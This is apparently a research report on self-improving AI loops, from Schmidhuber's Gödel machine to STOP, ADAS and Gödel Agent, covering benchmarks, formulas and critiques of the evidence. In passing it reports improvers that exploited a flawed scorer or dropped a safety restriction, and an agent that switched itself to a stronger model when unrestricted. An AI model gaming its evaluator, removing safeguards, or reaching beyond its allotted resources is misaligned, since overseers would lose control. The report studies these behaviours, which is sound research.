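# Self-referential improvement loops in AI: the record from the Self-Taught Optimizer to the Darwin Gödel Machine

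## What a self-referential improvement loop is

A self-referential improvement loop is a process in which a program that improves software also improves itself. Since 2023, researchers have built such loops with large language models. Two examples are the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025). In a typical loop, a language model reads the code that directs its own work, then proposes and writes a change. The researchers test the changed version on a set of programming problems, and if it does well, it carries out the next round of rewriting. The idea is much older than large language models. It draws interest because it might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each gain makes the system better at producing the next. Whether the loops built so far achieve this is disputed.

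### Models, scaffolds and agents

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on a vast body of data and used for many purposes. In this report it is always a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. By itself, it keeps no memory between calls and cannot open files or run programs. The code around it, called the scaffold or, in some papers, the harness, supplies these abilities. The scaffold includes the written instructions (prompts), the tools, the stored notes, and the logic that determines when to call the model and what to do with its output. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the model's weights and Σ for the scaffold. A coding agent is an agent whose tools let it read, edit and run code.

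An example in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the second half of the pair matters. An agent has to add a missing check to a file of 3,093 lines. With a file-editing tool, it issues one command that names lines 404 to 407 and gives the replacement text. The tool makes the change and displays the edited passage. If the edit would cause a syntax error, the tool discards it, shows the error and lets the model try again.

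Without the tool, the model has only ordinary Linux shell commands. It can rewrite the entire file to change four lines, or it can use a search-and-replace utility that works well only for single lines. Neither method displays the file afterwards, so a mistake can go unnoticed until something else fails. With GPT-4 Turbo as the model in both cases, the agent solved 18.0% of 300 real software bugs with the editing tool and 10.3% without it.

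Scores vary even more between whole scaffolds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4's score on those 300 bugs ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with the best one. A loop that rewrites scaffolds could make gains within that range, but engineers have since made some of them by hand. *SWE-Edit* (2026) describes a shell tool plus an editor that replaces exact strings as current best practice. A loop that starts from a bare agent and arrives at a good editor has made a real gain, but possibly one that engineers had already made.

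A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Held-out tasks are kept out of the search for a better agent and used only to check the result. They are necessary because picking the top scorer from many versions selects partly for luck and partly for behavior that suits the particular tasks used in the search. Yang and colleagues developed their design on examples from a development set and reported their main results on separate test tasks.

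### Three ways to raise a score

An agent's score can go up because it searches more, because its scaffold has changed, or because its model has changed. Accounts of self-improving AI often don't distinguish between these causes.

More search gives the agent more attempts without changing the agent itself. It might write ten fixes for a bug and submit the one that passes its own checks, or revise a draft several times. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that these gains disappear when the task ends. The agent starts the next task with the same θ and Σ.

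Rewriting the scaffold changes Σ and leaves θ alone, so the model is frozen. The change persists, so an editing tool written in one session is still available in the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine works this way, largely because training models takes so much computing power. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) envisage agents that also train new models, but leave this to future work.

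Changing the model means training it further, which alters θ. Ren and colleagues describe this as slower, more expensive and harder to reverse than editing a scaffold. Its effects are also broader, since new weights can alter everything the model does, under any scaffold.

In practice, lasting self-improvement is hard to distinguish from additional search. A rewritten scaffold may prompt the model to produce several fixes and choose among them. The rewrite is lasting, but its effect is more search on each task, which a human could have achieved by raising the budget. The loop as a whole also searches. If it generates eighty versions of an agent and tests them all, the best will probably outscore the first even if none of the rewriting was any good, because scores vary by chance. A rising score is therefore weak evidence of what caused the rise. To find the cause, researchers need an ablation,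 in which they rerun the experiment with one component removed and the rest, including the budget, held constant.

An improvement is recursive only if it makes an agent better at improving agents, not just better at its other tasks. Suppose a loop adds a page of advice about Django, a Python project that supplies many benchmark problems, to an agent's instructions. The agent will fix more Django bugs, but it will be no better at rewriting scaffolds, so the next round of the loop will go no faster. A direct test of whether an improvement is recursive would give the old and new agents the same program to improve, with the same budget, and compare the results.

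Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a higher score on coding benchmarks indicates better coding, and therefore a better ability to self-modify. They reason that an agent's scaffold is code, so modifying it is a coding task. This is plausible for writing the change but less obviously true for choosing it, because a benchmark task describes what is wrong, whereas an agent trying to improve itself has to work out what it lacks.

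Chen and colleagues set a stricter standard. They say open-ended recursive self-improvement requires a system that also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external measure. They call improvement against a fixed evaluator, such as an unchanging benchmark, bounded self-refinement, no matter how fast the system improves. They put nearly all of the 1,250 papers in this category.

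### From proof to test

The classic form of the idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that an "intelligence explosion" might follow once machines could design machines more capable than themselves. The first such machine, he wrote, would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good offered no mechanism. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on mechanisms from the 1980s onward, and *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) set out the most rigorous of them. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

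A Gödel machine starts with a program that acts on the world, perhaps clumsily, and a second program that searches for proofs. Its memory also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its builders know about the environment, and its goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

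Here s is the state of the machine, Env the state of the environment, r the reward at each step, t the present and T the end of the machine's life. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites of the machine's code, and for each it looks for a proof of one theorem:

u(make this rewrite now) > u(carry on without it)

The machine carries out the rewrite only when it has the proof, and the rewrite may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side is hard to exceed. It is the utility of continuing to search without making the rewrite, so it already counts every better rewrite the search might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and its starting point. The left-hand side includes the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, so a single proof covers both getting better at tasks and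 getting better at improving.

Requiring proof also limits the Gödel machine. Gödel's results imply that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, including those it could prove only with more time or memory. Some improvements are easy to prove, such as doubling a subroutine's speed with negligible overhead, which is almost certainly worthwhile whatever the exact utilities. But in a look back over 75 years of the field, Schmidhuber (2006) conceded that theoretically optimal methods of this family had not yet produced practical problem solvers, because their initial overhead could be so large.

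The difficulty is worse for an agent built on a language model, because nobody has axioms from which to derive how a network with billions of weights will respond to a new tool. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool for running tests, which may confuse an agent whose model learned to work with a different setup, even though the tool sounds purely beneficial. Yang and colleagues had seen something similar when they gave their agent a search tool modelled on the ones in human programmers' editors, which shows results one at a time. The agent paged through every result until it had used up its budget, and it scored 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool.

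So the later systems make the change first, then run the new version and score it. This approach is older than the Gödel machine. In the 1990s Schmidhuber and his colleagues built learning programs that modified their own learning rules. Their success-story algorithm undid any modification that was not followed by a higher rate of reward. He considered proof the more powerful method in theory. A test score covers a finite set of tasks on one occasion, is partly luck, and does not measure how a change affects later changes. A loop that keeps only immediate gains can also get stuck on a version that no single change improves, even though a better design is several changes away.

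### SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot

Most of this testing uses two benchmarks. One, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as a report of a fault or missing feature that the project's developers have since dealt with. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and it has to edit the code without seeing the tests that score its work. Some of these tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent has solved the problem. The others passed both before and after, so they check whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent gets credit for a problem only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of the 500 problems it solves.

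"Verified" refers to a screening by 93 professional developers. OpenAI hired them because many problems in the original, larger SWE-bench were unfair. One problem required the agent to reproduce the exact wording of a warning message that the problem description never mentioned. Three developers examined each of 1,699 problems, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded it; 68.3% were excluded. Most of the remaining problems are small. The developers judged that 196 would take an experienced programmer under 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

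The screening still missed many flawed problems. In February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. Reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model often failed, which is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole benchmark. Every leading model OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory, which means that material was in its training data.

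These faults distort rankings of models more than comparisons within one loop. A frozen model has memorized the same fixes at the end of a run as at the start, so memorization inflates scores throughout the run more than it explains a rise in them. It could still explain part of a rise if a better scaffold helps the model use what it memorized.

Polyglot is smaller and less well known, and Zhang and colleagues chose it partly because models are less likely to have trained on it. It contains 225 of the hardest exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*. Most require writing a solution from scratch in one file, whereas SWE-bench problems require repairs that may involve several. Unit tests, short programs that check the code's output, score each exercise. On the public leaderboard, a model that fails can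 see the test results and try once more, a measure called pass@2. Zhang and colleagues allow one attempt and no view of the tests, which is pass@1. Their scores therefore look low beside the leaderboard's and are not directly comparable with them. The best leaderboard score listed in LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot* is 88.0%.

### The dispute

Skeptics of recursive self-improvement hold that a complex system gets harder to improve as it improves. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves made a well-known version of this argument in 2011, in response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of runaway progress by 2045. They called the effect the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain is "getting harder as we learn more". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argue that the same brake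 acts on AI research, so trying to build AI without first understanding the brain would be no quicker.

Progress can stall even if each generation of agents is better at designing than the one before. Suppose that the work of designing an agent grows with the square of the agent's ability, that a designer's output is proportional to its own ability, and that every generation has the same amount of time. If designers of ability 1 can build an agent of ability 2, that agent can build one of 2.83, which can build one of 3.36, with later generations approaching 4 but never passing it. If the work grew only in proportion to ability, each generation would have twice the ability of the last. The disagreement is largely about which of these cases is closer to reality, and AI Impacts objects that Allen provides too little measurement to tell.

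One reply is that improvement does not depend on understanding. Cannon (2011) made this argument within days in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, but he based it on brain scanning. He argued that a sufficiently detailed copy of a brain would think whether or not anyone understood how. The version relevant to self-referential loops is based on evolution. Natural selection produced the brain through variation and the survival of what worked, without a designer who understood it, and Zhang and colleagues present their system as a counterpart of that process. Language models give the reply some support, since their makers produced them by training and still cannot explain in detail how they work.

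The evolutionary argument removes understanding as a requirement, but it leaves open how many trials each improvement takes. Every trial in these loops involves running an agent through a benchmark. If helpful changes become rarer as the agent gets better, each gain will take more trials, so a skeptic can accept the whole argument and still expect progress to level off. The changes are also guided, unlike mutations in nature. The model reads the records of its failures and proposes a fix, so the loop does depend on some understanding of its own code, and that code tends to grow with every round.

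## The Self-Taught Optimizer (2023)

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, is a loop in which a short program uses a language model to improve other programs, then applies the same procedure to its own code. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* as the first use of language models for recursively self-improving code generation. Their 2024 revision adds two baselines and a third language model.

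STOP is much simpler than a coding agent. Its starting program is about twenty lines of Python, with no tools for opening files or running commands, and it works on small algorithmic puzzles instead of real software bugs. The programs are short enough that the paper prints several in full, so readers can check what the loop changed.

### Improvers and the meta-utility

A task in STOP has two parts. One is a solution s, which is the source code of a program. The other is a utility u, a function that runs such a program and returns a score. An improver I takes both, along with a language model L, and returns a new solution:

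s′ = I(u, s, L), ideally with u(s′) well above u(s)

An improver is also source code, so it can serve as the solution in a task of its own. That task needs a utility that scores improvers. Zelikman and colleagues use the meta-utility û, which is the average score of the programs an improver produces across a set D of other tasks, called downstream tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

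The whole loop is then one line, repeated for a fixed number of rounds:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

The previous improver, I_{t−1}, appears twice on the right, first as the program that makes the improvements and then as the program it improves.

The meta-utility measures how well an improver handles downstream tasks, not how well it improves improvers. Zelikman and colleagues assume that the two abilities tend to go together, as Zhang and colleagues later assumed for coding agents. A direct measure is hard to define without circularity, but the paper's appendix gives one based on flipping a coin that lands heads with probability λ. On heads, the improver is scored on the downstream tasks. On tails, it rewrites itself, and the coin is flipped again for the rewritten version. With λ = 1/2, half the weight falls on the improver's present ability, a quarter on its ability after one rewrite,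 an eighth after two, and so on. An improver could score well only by being good at both the downstream tasks and improving improvers. This measure takes more computation to evaluate, and the experiments use the simpler meta-utility.

The downstream tasks are also only a sample of those an improver might face. The paper proves a bound on the resulting error. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every improver of up to l characters, the average over n sampled tasks differs from the true expected score by less than

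ε = √( (l ln k + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where k is the number of characters in the alphabet and all scores lie between 0 and 1. For an improver of 1,000 characters and an alphabet of 100, ε falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 4,600. The main experiment uses n = 5, where the bound guarantees nothing. The case for STOP therefore depends on its test results.

### One round of the loop

The starting program, or seed improver, inserts the current solution and the utility's source code into a fixed prompt template, with an instruction to be creative, propose a new idea and then implement it. It sends this prompt to the model several times in one batch, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the model's output is). It extracts the code from each response, scores every candidate with the utility, and returns the one with the highest score. Zelikman and colleagues saw fewer substantial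 improvements when they replaced the utility's source code with a plain English description.

In the first round, the solution in the template is the seed improver's own code, and the utility is the meta-utility. The published example allows six calls to the model with up to six responses each. The seed makes one call, so it gets six rewrites of itself.

The meta-utility scores each rewrite by running it as an improver. It gives the rewrite a downstream task, a crude starting program and a fresh allowance of six calls. The rewrite returns the best program it can find, and the task's utility scores that program. Because the model's responses vary, the meta-utility repeats this five times and averages the scores. The best of the six rewrites becomes I_1, which is then run on its own code in the second round.

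Scoring each rewrite takes many model calls. A round took about 3,000 GPT-4 calls, so five runs of three rounds would need about 45,000. Zelikman and colleagues regard this as a one-time requirement, because the finished improver can work on any number of later tasks.

Two features of the seed improver affect how to read the results. It uses only six of the 36 responses it may request for each task, so a rewrite can score higher just by using more of them. It also chooses only among the new candidates. If all are worse than the original, it still returns one, and the next round starts from a weaker improver.

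The prompt for rewriting an improver shows that the meta-utility is an average over downstream tasks but does not identify them, so the model cannot write advice about a particular puzzle into the improver. Selection can still favor improvers suited to that puzzle, because the loop keeps whichever rewrite happens to do best on it.

### Learning parity with noise

The main experiment has one downstream task, learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits with a label that depends on a hidden set of positions. For example, if the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 9, the label is 1 when an odd number of those three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. In the published version of the task, a program receives 100 labelled strings, about 5% of them with the wrong label, and must predict the labels of 20 new ones, for which guessing would average 50% accuracy.

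Without wrong labels, the problem is a set of simultaneous equations that a standard method solves quickly. Computer scientists conjecture that no efficient method exists for long strings when some labels are wrong. With ten bits, however, there are only 1,024 possible sets of positions, so a program can try them all. The right set will agree with about 95 of the 100 labels, and a wrong one usually with about 50. A nearly perfect program therefore takes only a few lines, and an improver's score largely reflects how reliably it gets the model to write one that runs within the time limit.

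Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop five times with GPT-4. During the search, they scored programs on 20 random instances of the problem and tested the resulting improvers on 50 others. The seed improver scored 61%. The average over the five runs rose in each of the first three rounds, though the paper shows the later scores only in a graph.

The revised paper compares these results with two improvers that do not improve themselves, each run ten times. The chain-of-thought baseline is the seed improver limited to a single response, with no scoring. It reached 57.7% on runs without errors and 49.6% when runs with errors were included. The greedy iterative baseline makes as many calls as it is allowed, keeps the best program, and repeats the process from that program until the budget runs out. It reached 64.2%, with a standard error of 0.9 points.

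The greedy baseline is the more informative of the two because it scores about three points higher than the seed just by using the allowance in an obvious way. An improved improver's score is evidence of a better strategy only if it beats 64.2%, not just the seed's 61%.

Neither baseline isolates the effect of self-reference. To do that, the seed would have to carry out every rewrite:

I_t = I_0(û, I_{t−1}, L)

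If this version did as well, the improved improvers would have contributed nothing to their successors, and the gain would come from revising the same code repeatedly. The paper reports no such run. The first round cannot settle this, because the seed improver does the rewriting in both versions. A better improver could have produced a better rewrite only from the second round on.

Scores may not rise steadily within a single run. An improver that is better at puzzle programs may be worse at rewriting its own code, which is longer and has a different purpose. The scores are also noisy, so the loop sometimes keeps a rewrite that scored well by luck over a better one. Since the seed improver discards the version it started from, a bad batch of rewrites can lower the score. Averaging over five runs smooths out such setbacks, though five is a small number.

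### Transfer to other tasks

Held-out tasks of other kinds are a better test of an improver. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers that the parity experiment had produced after four rounds and ran it unchanged on five new tasks. It beat the seed improver on all five.

| Task | Starting program | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
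| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The gains range from 1.5 points to almost 54, partly because the percentages do not all measure the same thing. For 3-SAT, the score is the share of logic puzzles solved. In maxcut, the task is to divide a network into two groups with as much weight as possible on the links between them, and the score is a rescaled total. The 2023 version gives the same maxcut results as 587.2 and 742.7.

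Quadratic assignment leaves little room for improvement, even for an excellent program. The program has to place 15 facilities in 15 locations, and the raw score is mostly a sum of 225 products of random numbers between 0 and 1. Under the published scoring code, this sum is about 52 for a typical placement, and most other placements are within a point or two of that. The improved improver's result is 8% above the starting program's in relative terms, which may be a fair share of the possible improvement.

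3-SAT is at the other extreme. For each puzzle, the program has ten milliseconds to find true-or-false values for 50 variables that satisfy 200 conditions. Under the published scoring, if the program runs out of time on one puzzle, it scores zero on the whole set of 100. An improver therefore tends to score zero until it finds a program that is fast enough, and then its score rises sharply.

The improved improver is well suited to tasks like this because it makes more attempts. Its code, which Zelikman and colleagues print in full, sends the model three batches of requests, at temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, where the seed sends one. It pools the results and returns the best. Another line adjusts the temperatures according to the scores, but this has no effect because the program is already working through the original list.

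By a rough calculation, the extra batches alone could explain more than half of the gain on both 3-SAT and parity without noise. Suppose each batch either finds an essentially perfect program or makes no progress. The seed's 21.2% on 3-SAT would then mean that one batch succeeds 21.2% of the time, and at least one of three independent batches would succeed in 1 − 0.788³ = 51% of cases. For parity without noise, where failure still earns 50%, the same reasoning gives 73%.

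On string grid distance, where the program has to find a string of As and Bs at a given distance from another string, the calculation predicts 45%, but the improver scored 56.7%. The difference would have to come from the range of temperatures, the altered wording of the prompt, or luck. Luck is hard to rule out because the results have no error margins.

Zelikman and colleagues compare the improved improver only with the seed on these tasks. A seed that sent three batches would have been a tougher comparison. The transfer result is good evidence that the loop found something generally useful, but much of the improvement may come from making more attempts.

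### Why weaker models made their improvers worse

With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell over the rounds. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote a better improver, but only three of its 25 runs (12%) gained at least 3%. Its ideas were generally reasonable, according to Zelikman and colleagues, but its code was often too simple or wrong.

In STOP, the selected candidate carries out the next round, so a bad one can do more harm than in an ordinary search, where it wastes only one attempt. GPT-3.5 tended to propose strategies, such as randomly replacing text in each line with a small probability, that did little harm to a short puzzle program but damaged an improver. If each line has a 2% chance of breaking, a five-line program survives intact 90% of the time, but a fifty-line improver only 36% of the time. The meta-utility tests strategies only on the short programs, so it can give a high score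 to one that ruins the improver in the next round.

A run could also get stuck. When most of the proposed strategies made programs worse, an improver with a bug that made it return its input unchanged could score highest. When it was applied to itself in the next round, it returned itself, so the run stopped improving.

The seed improver scored 65% on parity with noise when it used GPT-3.5 and 61% when it used GPT-4. Zelikman and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to GPT-4's tendency to write elaborate programs that ran out of time, such as one that trained a neural network for a thousand passes over the data. GPT-3.5's higher initial score did not lead to better self-improvement. This casts doubt on the assumption behind the meta-utility, that an improver that scores higher on tasks is also better at improving itself, although two models are too few to show how often the assumption fails.

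### The strategies GPT-4 wrote

Most of GPT-4's rewrites applied a textbook optimization method and used the model to carry out its steps. The most common method was beam search, which keeps the best few candidates at each stage and tries to improve each of them. It resembles Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold that other researchers published after September 2021, when the training data for this version of GPT-4 ended.

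GPT-4 also often wrote genetic algorithms, which treat programs as a population, combine pairs of them and make random changes (mutations). Many of these algorithms could hardly have worked, because they replaced random characters or joined the first part of one program to the last part of another. The better ones had the language model combine and mutate the programs, so the results were likely to be working code.

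Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end. It does so less often as the search goes on. In GPT-4's version, the probability of accepting a candidate that lowers the score by Δ is e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 1 and is meant to shrink. At the start, the program would accept a loss of ten percentage points about 90% of the time.

Other rewrites treated the search as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between machines with unknown payouts. One version adds a bonus to the score of each candidate that it has tried only a few times:

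score + √( 2 ln N / n )

Here n is the number of tries that candidate has had, and N is the total number of tries for all candidates. Another improver applies the same idea to the choice of temperature. Its published code would stop with an error on the first pass, because it looks for the best entry in a table that is still empty. GPT-4 also wrote improvers that revised a program one function at a time, and others that gave the model a different hint with each request, such as reducing memory use.

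Not all of these became the next improver, and some came from an earlier version of the seed. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 did not invent the methods. They consider it new that GPT-4 automatically applied them to the code that directs a language model, which requires deciding which part of the problem each step of a method corresponds to.

### An improver after ten rounds

The paper prints one improver that had gone through ten rounds. It keeps a list of the three best programs so far, starting with three copies of the original. It requests a batch of candidates for each entry, with more requests for entries that score higher. The temperature starts at 1 and falls towards 0.1 as the budget runs out, so the candidates become less varied. Initially, one batch in ten uses double the temperature to search more widely.

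After scoring a batch, the improver adds any candidate that beats the current entry and trims the list to the best three. It counts the improvements from double-temperature batches and from the other batches, then runs the more successful kind more often. It stops when the budget runs out or after three failures in a row.

A flaw disables much of what looks like a considerable advance on the seed. The improver writes its prompt only once, before the search begins, so every request shows the model the original program, even when the list contains better ones. The list affects how many responses the improver requests and what counts as an improvement, but the model cannot build on an earlier success. In effect, the improver samples repeatedly from one prompt at different temperatures and keeps the best result. The greedy baseline, as described, does build on its successes, and its design is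 far simpler.

The loop cannot directly detect such a flaw, because it receives only scores. On small puzzles, where a good program takes a few lines, a fresh attempt may be nearly as good as a revision. The flaw would then lower scores only slightly, and selecting for higher scores would do little to remove it, though a harder task might have exposed it.

This improver gained its features gradually. The first round made the temperature depend on the number of calls. The second added the rule for stopping early and varied the number of requests. The random switch between ordinary and double temperature came only in the seventh round, and the count of which worked better came in the eighth. Zelikman and colleagues note that this was somewhat unusual. The rewrites generally became smaller and less creative as the rounds went on, even though the prompt still asked for something new and substantial.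 Later rounds mostly refined the existing idea, for example by storing scores to avoid computing them twice.

### Limits

Zelikman and colleagues do not describe STOP as full recursive self-improvement, because the language model is frozen. They also did not believe that the scaffolds STOP produced were better than those of human experts. The published examples support this view, since they contain errors and the seed does only modestly better than guessing.

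Unlike a Gödel machine, STOP can also adopt a rewrite that makes it worse and then use that version to produce the next one. It keeps only one improver at a time, so it has no earlier version to return to. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that keeping a population of improvers might help. Later systems did this by keeping archives of agents.

STOP needs a utility that is quick to compute and easy to describe, which many useful tasks lack. The utility must also be sound, because the loop will exploit its faults. A flaw in the parity task's scoring once produced an accuracy of over 1,000%. In a separate test, under 1% of the improvers generated by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 dropped a safety restriction.

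Cost kept the experiments small. Zelikman and colleagues considered benchmarks of real software problems, including SWE-bench, but decided against them because a single pass-or-fail problem gives a very noisy score, and running every candidate improver on a whole benchmark would have been too expensive. They expected whole-benchmark runs to become practical as smaller models improved and computing power got cheaper.

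## Gödel Agent and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (2024–2025)

Within two years of STOP, other researchers were running self-referential loops on established benchmarks, including a sample of SWE-bench Verified. Gödel Agent (2024) rewrites its own code while running and answers questions in reading, mathematics and science. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA (2025), edits its own files between rounds of testing and repairs real software. Both papers compare their systems with ADAS, an earlier system in which one agent designs others but never changes itself.

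### ADAS, a designer that stays the same

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) uses the name ADAS for the general project of inventing agents by automated search. In the paper's own method, Meta Agent Search, a meta-agent running GPT-4o writes the code of task agents, which run on the cheaper GPT-3.5. A framework of under 100 lines calls the model and formats prompts, so the meta-agent has to write only one function, which takes a question and returns an answer.

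In each round, the meta-agent receives a prompt containing the framework and an archive of all previous agents and their scores. The first entries are well-known human designs, such as chain-of-thought, which tells the model to reason step by step. The meta-agent describes a new design, implements it, and revises it twice to make it more original and remove errors. The new agent then answers a set of validation questions. If it crashes, the meta-agent can try up to five times to repair it. The agent and its score then go into the archive.

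Hu and colleagues ran 30 rounds on each of four benchmarks. DROP tests reading comprehension, MGSM tests grade-school mathematics in several languages, MMLU covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. On held-out MGSM questions, the best agent from the search scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best human design. On GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark not used in the search, it scored 69.5%, compared with 43.6%.

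The meta-agent's instructions and procedure are the same in round 30 as in round 1, so the loop is not self-referential. It corresponds to the control run missing from STOP, in which the original improver would make every change. Hu and colleagues suggest applying the search to the meta-agent itself but leave this to future work.

Hu and colleagues attribute much of their results to the archive of earlier agents. On a set of visual logic puzzles, the best agent combined three ideas about feedback that had first appeared in agents from rounds 5, 11 and 12 that had not scored well. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested the archive's value by varying which agents the meta-agent was given. In one version it was given every earlier agent, as in Hu and colleagues' work. In another it was given only the seven starting designs, so every new agent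 was an independent attempt. In a third it was given the seven best agents so far.

Averaged over the four benchmarks and three runs, the winning agents scored 52.2 on held-out questions with the full archive, 55.9 with the starting designs alone (independent attempts) and 55.2 with the best seven designs. The best starting design scored 49.0. Independent attempts therefore produced all of the gain, and using the full archive instead lowered the score. Using the best seven gave the highest score on MGSM, 53.5%, against 51.8% for independent attempts and 41.2% for the full archive, but three runs are too few to draw much from a gap of under two points.

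The search was also expensive, and Hu and colleagues spent about $300 on each run with these benchmarks. El and colleagues estimated that, on two of the four benchmarks, an automatically designed agent would have to answer about 15,000 questions before its cost per correct answer fell below that of a human design, and that on the other two its cost would never fall that low.

### How Gödel Agent rewrites itself

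Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, removed the division between the agent that designs and the agent that answers. They took the name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but their agent tests its rewrites instead of proving them useful. In their notation, π is the policy, the code that solves the task, and I is the code that improves the policy. ADAS updates only the policy, using the score r:

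π_{t+1} = I(π_t, r_t)

Gödel Agent can update both, given a goal g stated in its prompt:

π_{t+1}, I_{t+1} = I_t(π_t, I_t, r_t, g)

The agent does this by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a Python program while it runs. Its four basic actions are reading its own code from memory, testing its current policy on validation questions, replacing any of the code, and calling its improvement function again for another step.

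That last action lets a rewrite take effect while the agent is running. With an ordinary loop, Python would keep executing the version it started with, even after a rewrite. Yin and colleagues instead made the main function call itself. Each call looks up the function's current definition, so a rewritten version runs at the next step.

GPT-4o does the rewriting and GPT-3.5 answers the questions, as in ADAS. Yin and colleagues also gave the agent some help that the basic design does not require. The agent can write out a plan before it acts, and when an action fails, it drops the rest of its planned actions and carries the error message into the next step. Without planning, the MGSM score fell from 64.2% to 50.8%, and without error handling it fell to 49.4%. Removing the ready-made tool for running code lowered the score by only 7.1 points, and removing the one for calling a model lowered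 it by 3.8, since the agent could write replacements.

### Gödel Agent's scores

Yin and colleagues ran six independent cycles on each benchmark, with up to 30 steps per cycle. The table compares the results with those of Hu and colleagues, including a version of Meta Agent Search that began with an empty archive. DROP scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

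| Benchmark | Best human design | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 | 80.9 |
| MGSM | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 | 64.2 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 69.6 | 68.5 | 70.9 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 | 34.9 |

The margins of error are about one point for DROP and three for the others, so Gödel Agent's only clear lead over the standard Meta Agent Search is on MGSM. The version of Meta Agent Search with an empty archive did at least as well as Gödel Agent on that benchmark, even though its meta-agent never changed. The scores therefore give little reason to think that self-reference helped.

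The code that Gödel Agent wrote for MGSM asks GPT-3.5 for five answers, tells it to verify each step, and returns the most common answer. One of the human designs that Hu and colleagues tested also combines five answers, but it scored only 28.2%, 36 points below Gödel Agent. The instruction to verify each step seems unlikely to explain that gap. Yin and colleagues copied the comparison scores from Hu and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning those agents, so part of the gap may come from differences in how the two programs present questions and read answers.

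The Gödel Agent paper includes one comparison, in which 30 independent samples from the starting prompt stayed at around 30% on MGSM while Gödel Agent improved. This rules out that the improvement came from rerunning the starting policy until one run happened to score well. A more demanding control would have generated 30 independent rewrites of that policy and kept the best, as El and colleagues did for ADAS.

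Without restrictions, Gödel Agent's scores rose to 90.6% on MGSM and 55.7% on GPQA. Yin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the agent choosing to call GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5 on some tasks. This was a sensible way to raise the scores, but the improvement came from a stronger model that someone else had trained.

A complete 30-step process cost about $15 with Gödel Agent, compared with about $300 for Meta Agent Search. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to faster convergence, but they ran the process six times per benchmark, so the actual gap is smaller. Most of the cost of Meta Agent Search comes from running the task agents on test questions, while most of Gödel Agent's comes from processing a history that grows with every step.

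### What went wrong when it rewrote itself

Yin and colleagues repeated the process 100 times on MGSM to see how often it failed. The score dropped temporarily in 92 trials, and 14 trials ended with a worse policy than they started with. In 4 trials the program stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it used to improve itself.

Gödel Agent recovered in most trials because it could restore earlier code or try a different approach. STOP could not recover this way because it kept only the latest improver. But Gödel Agent's recovery depends on the model detecting the problem and on the improvement code still working, and nothing outside the running program keeps a safe copy.

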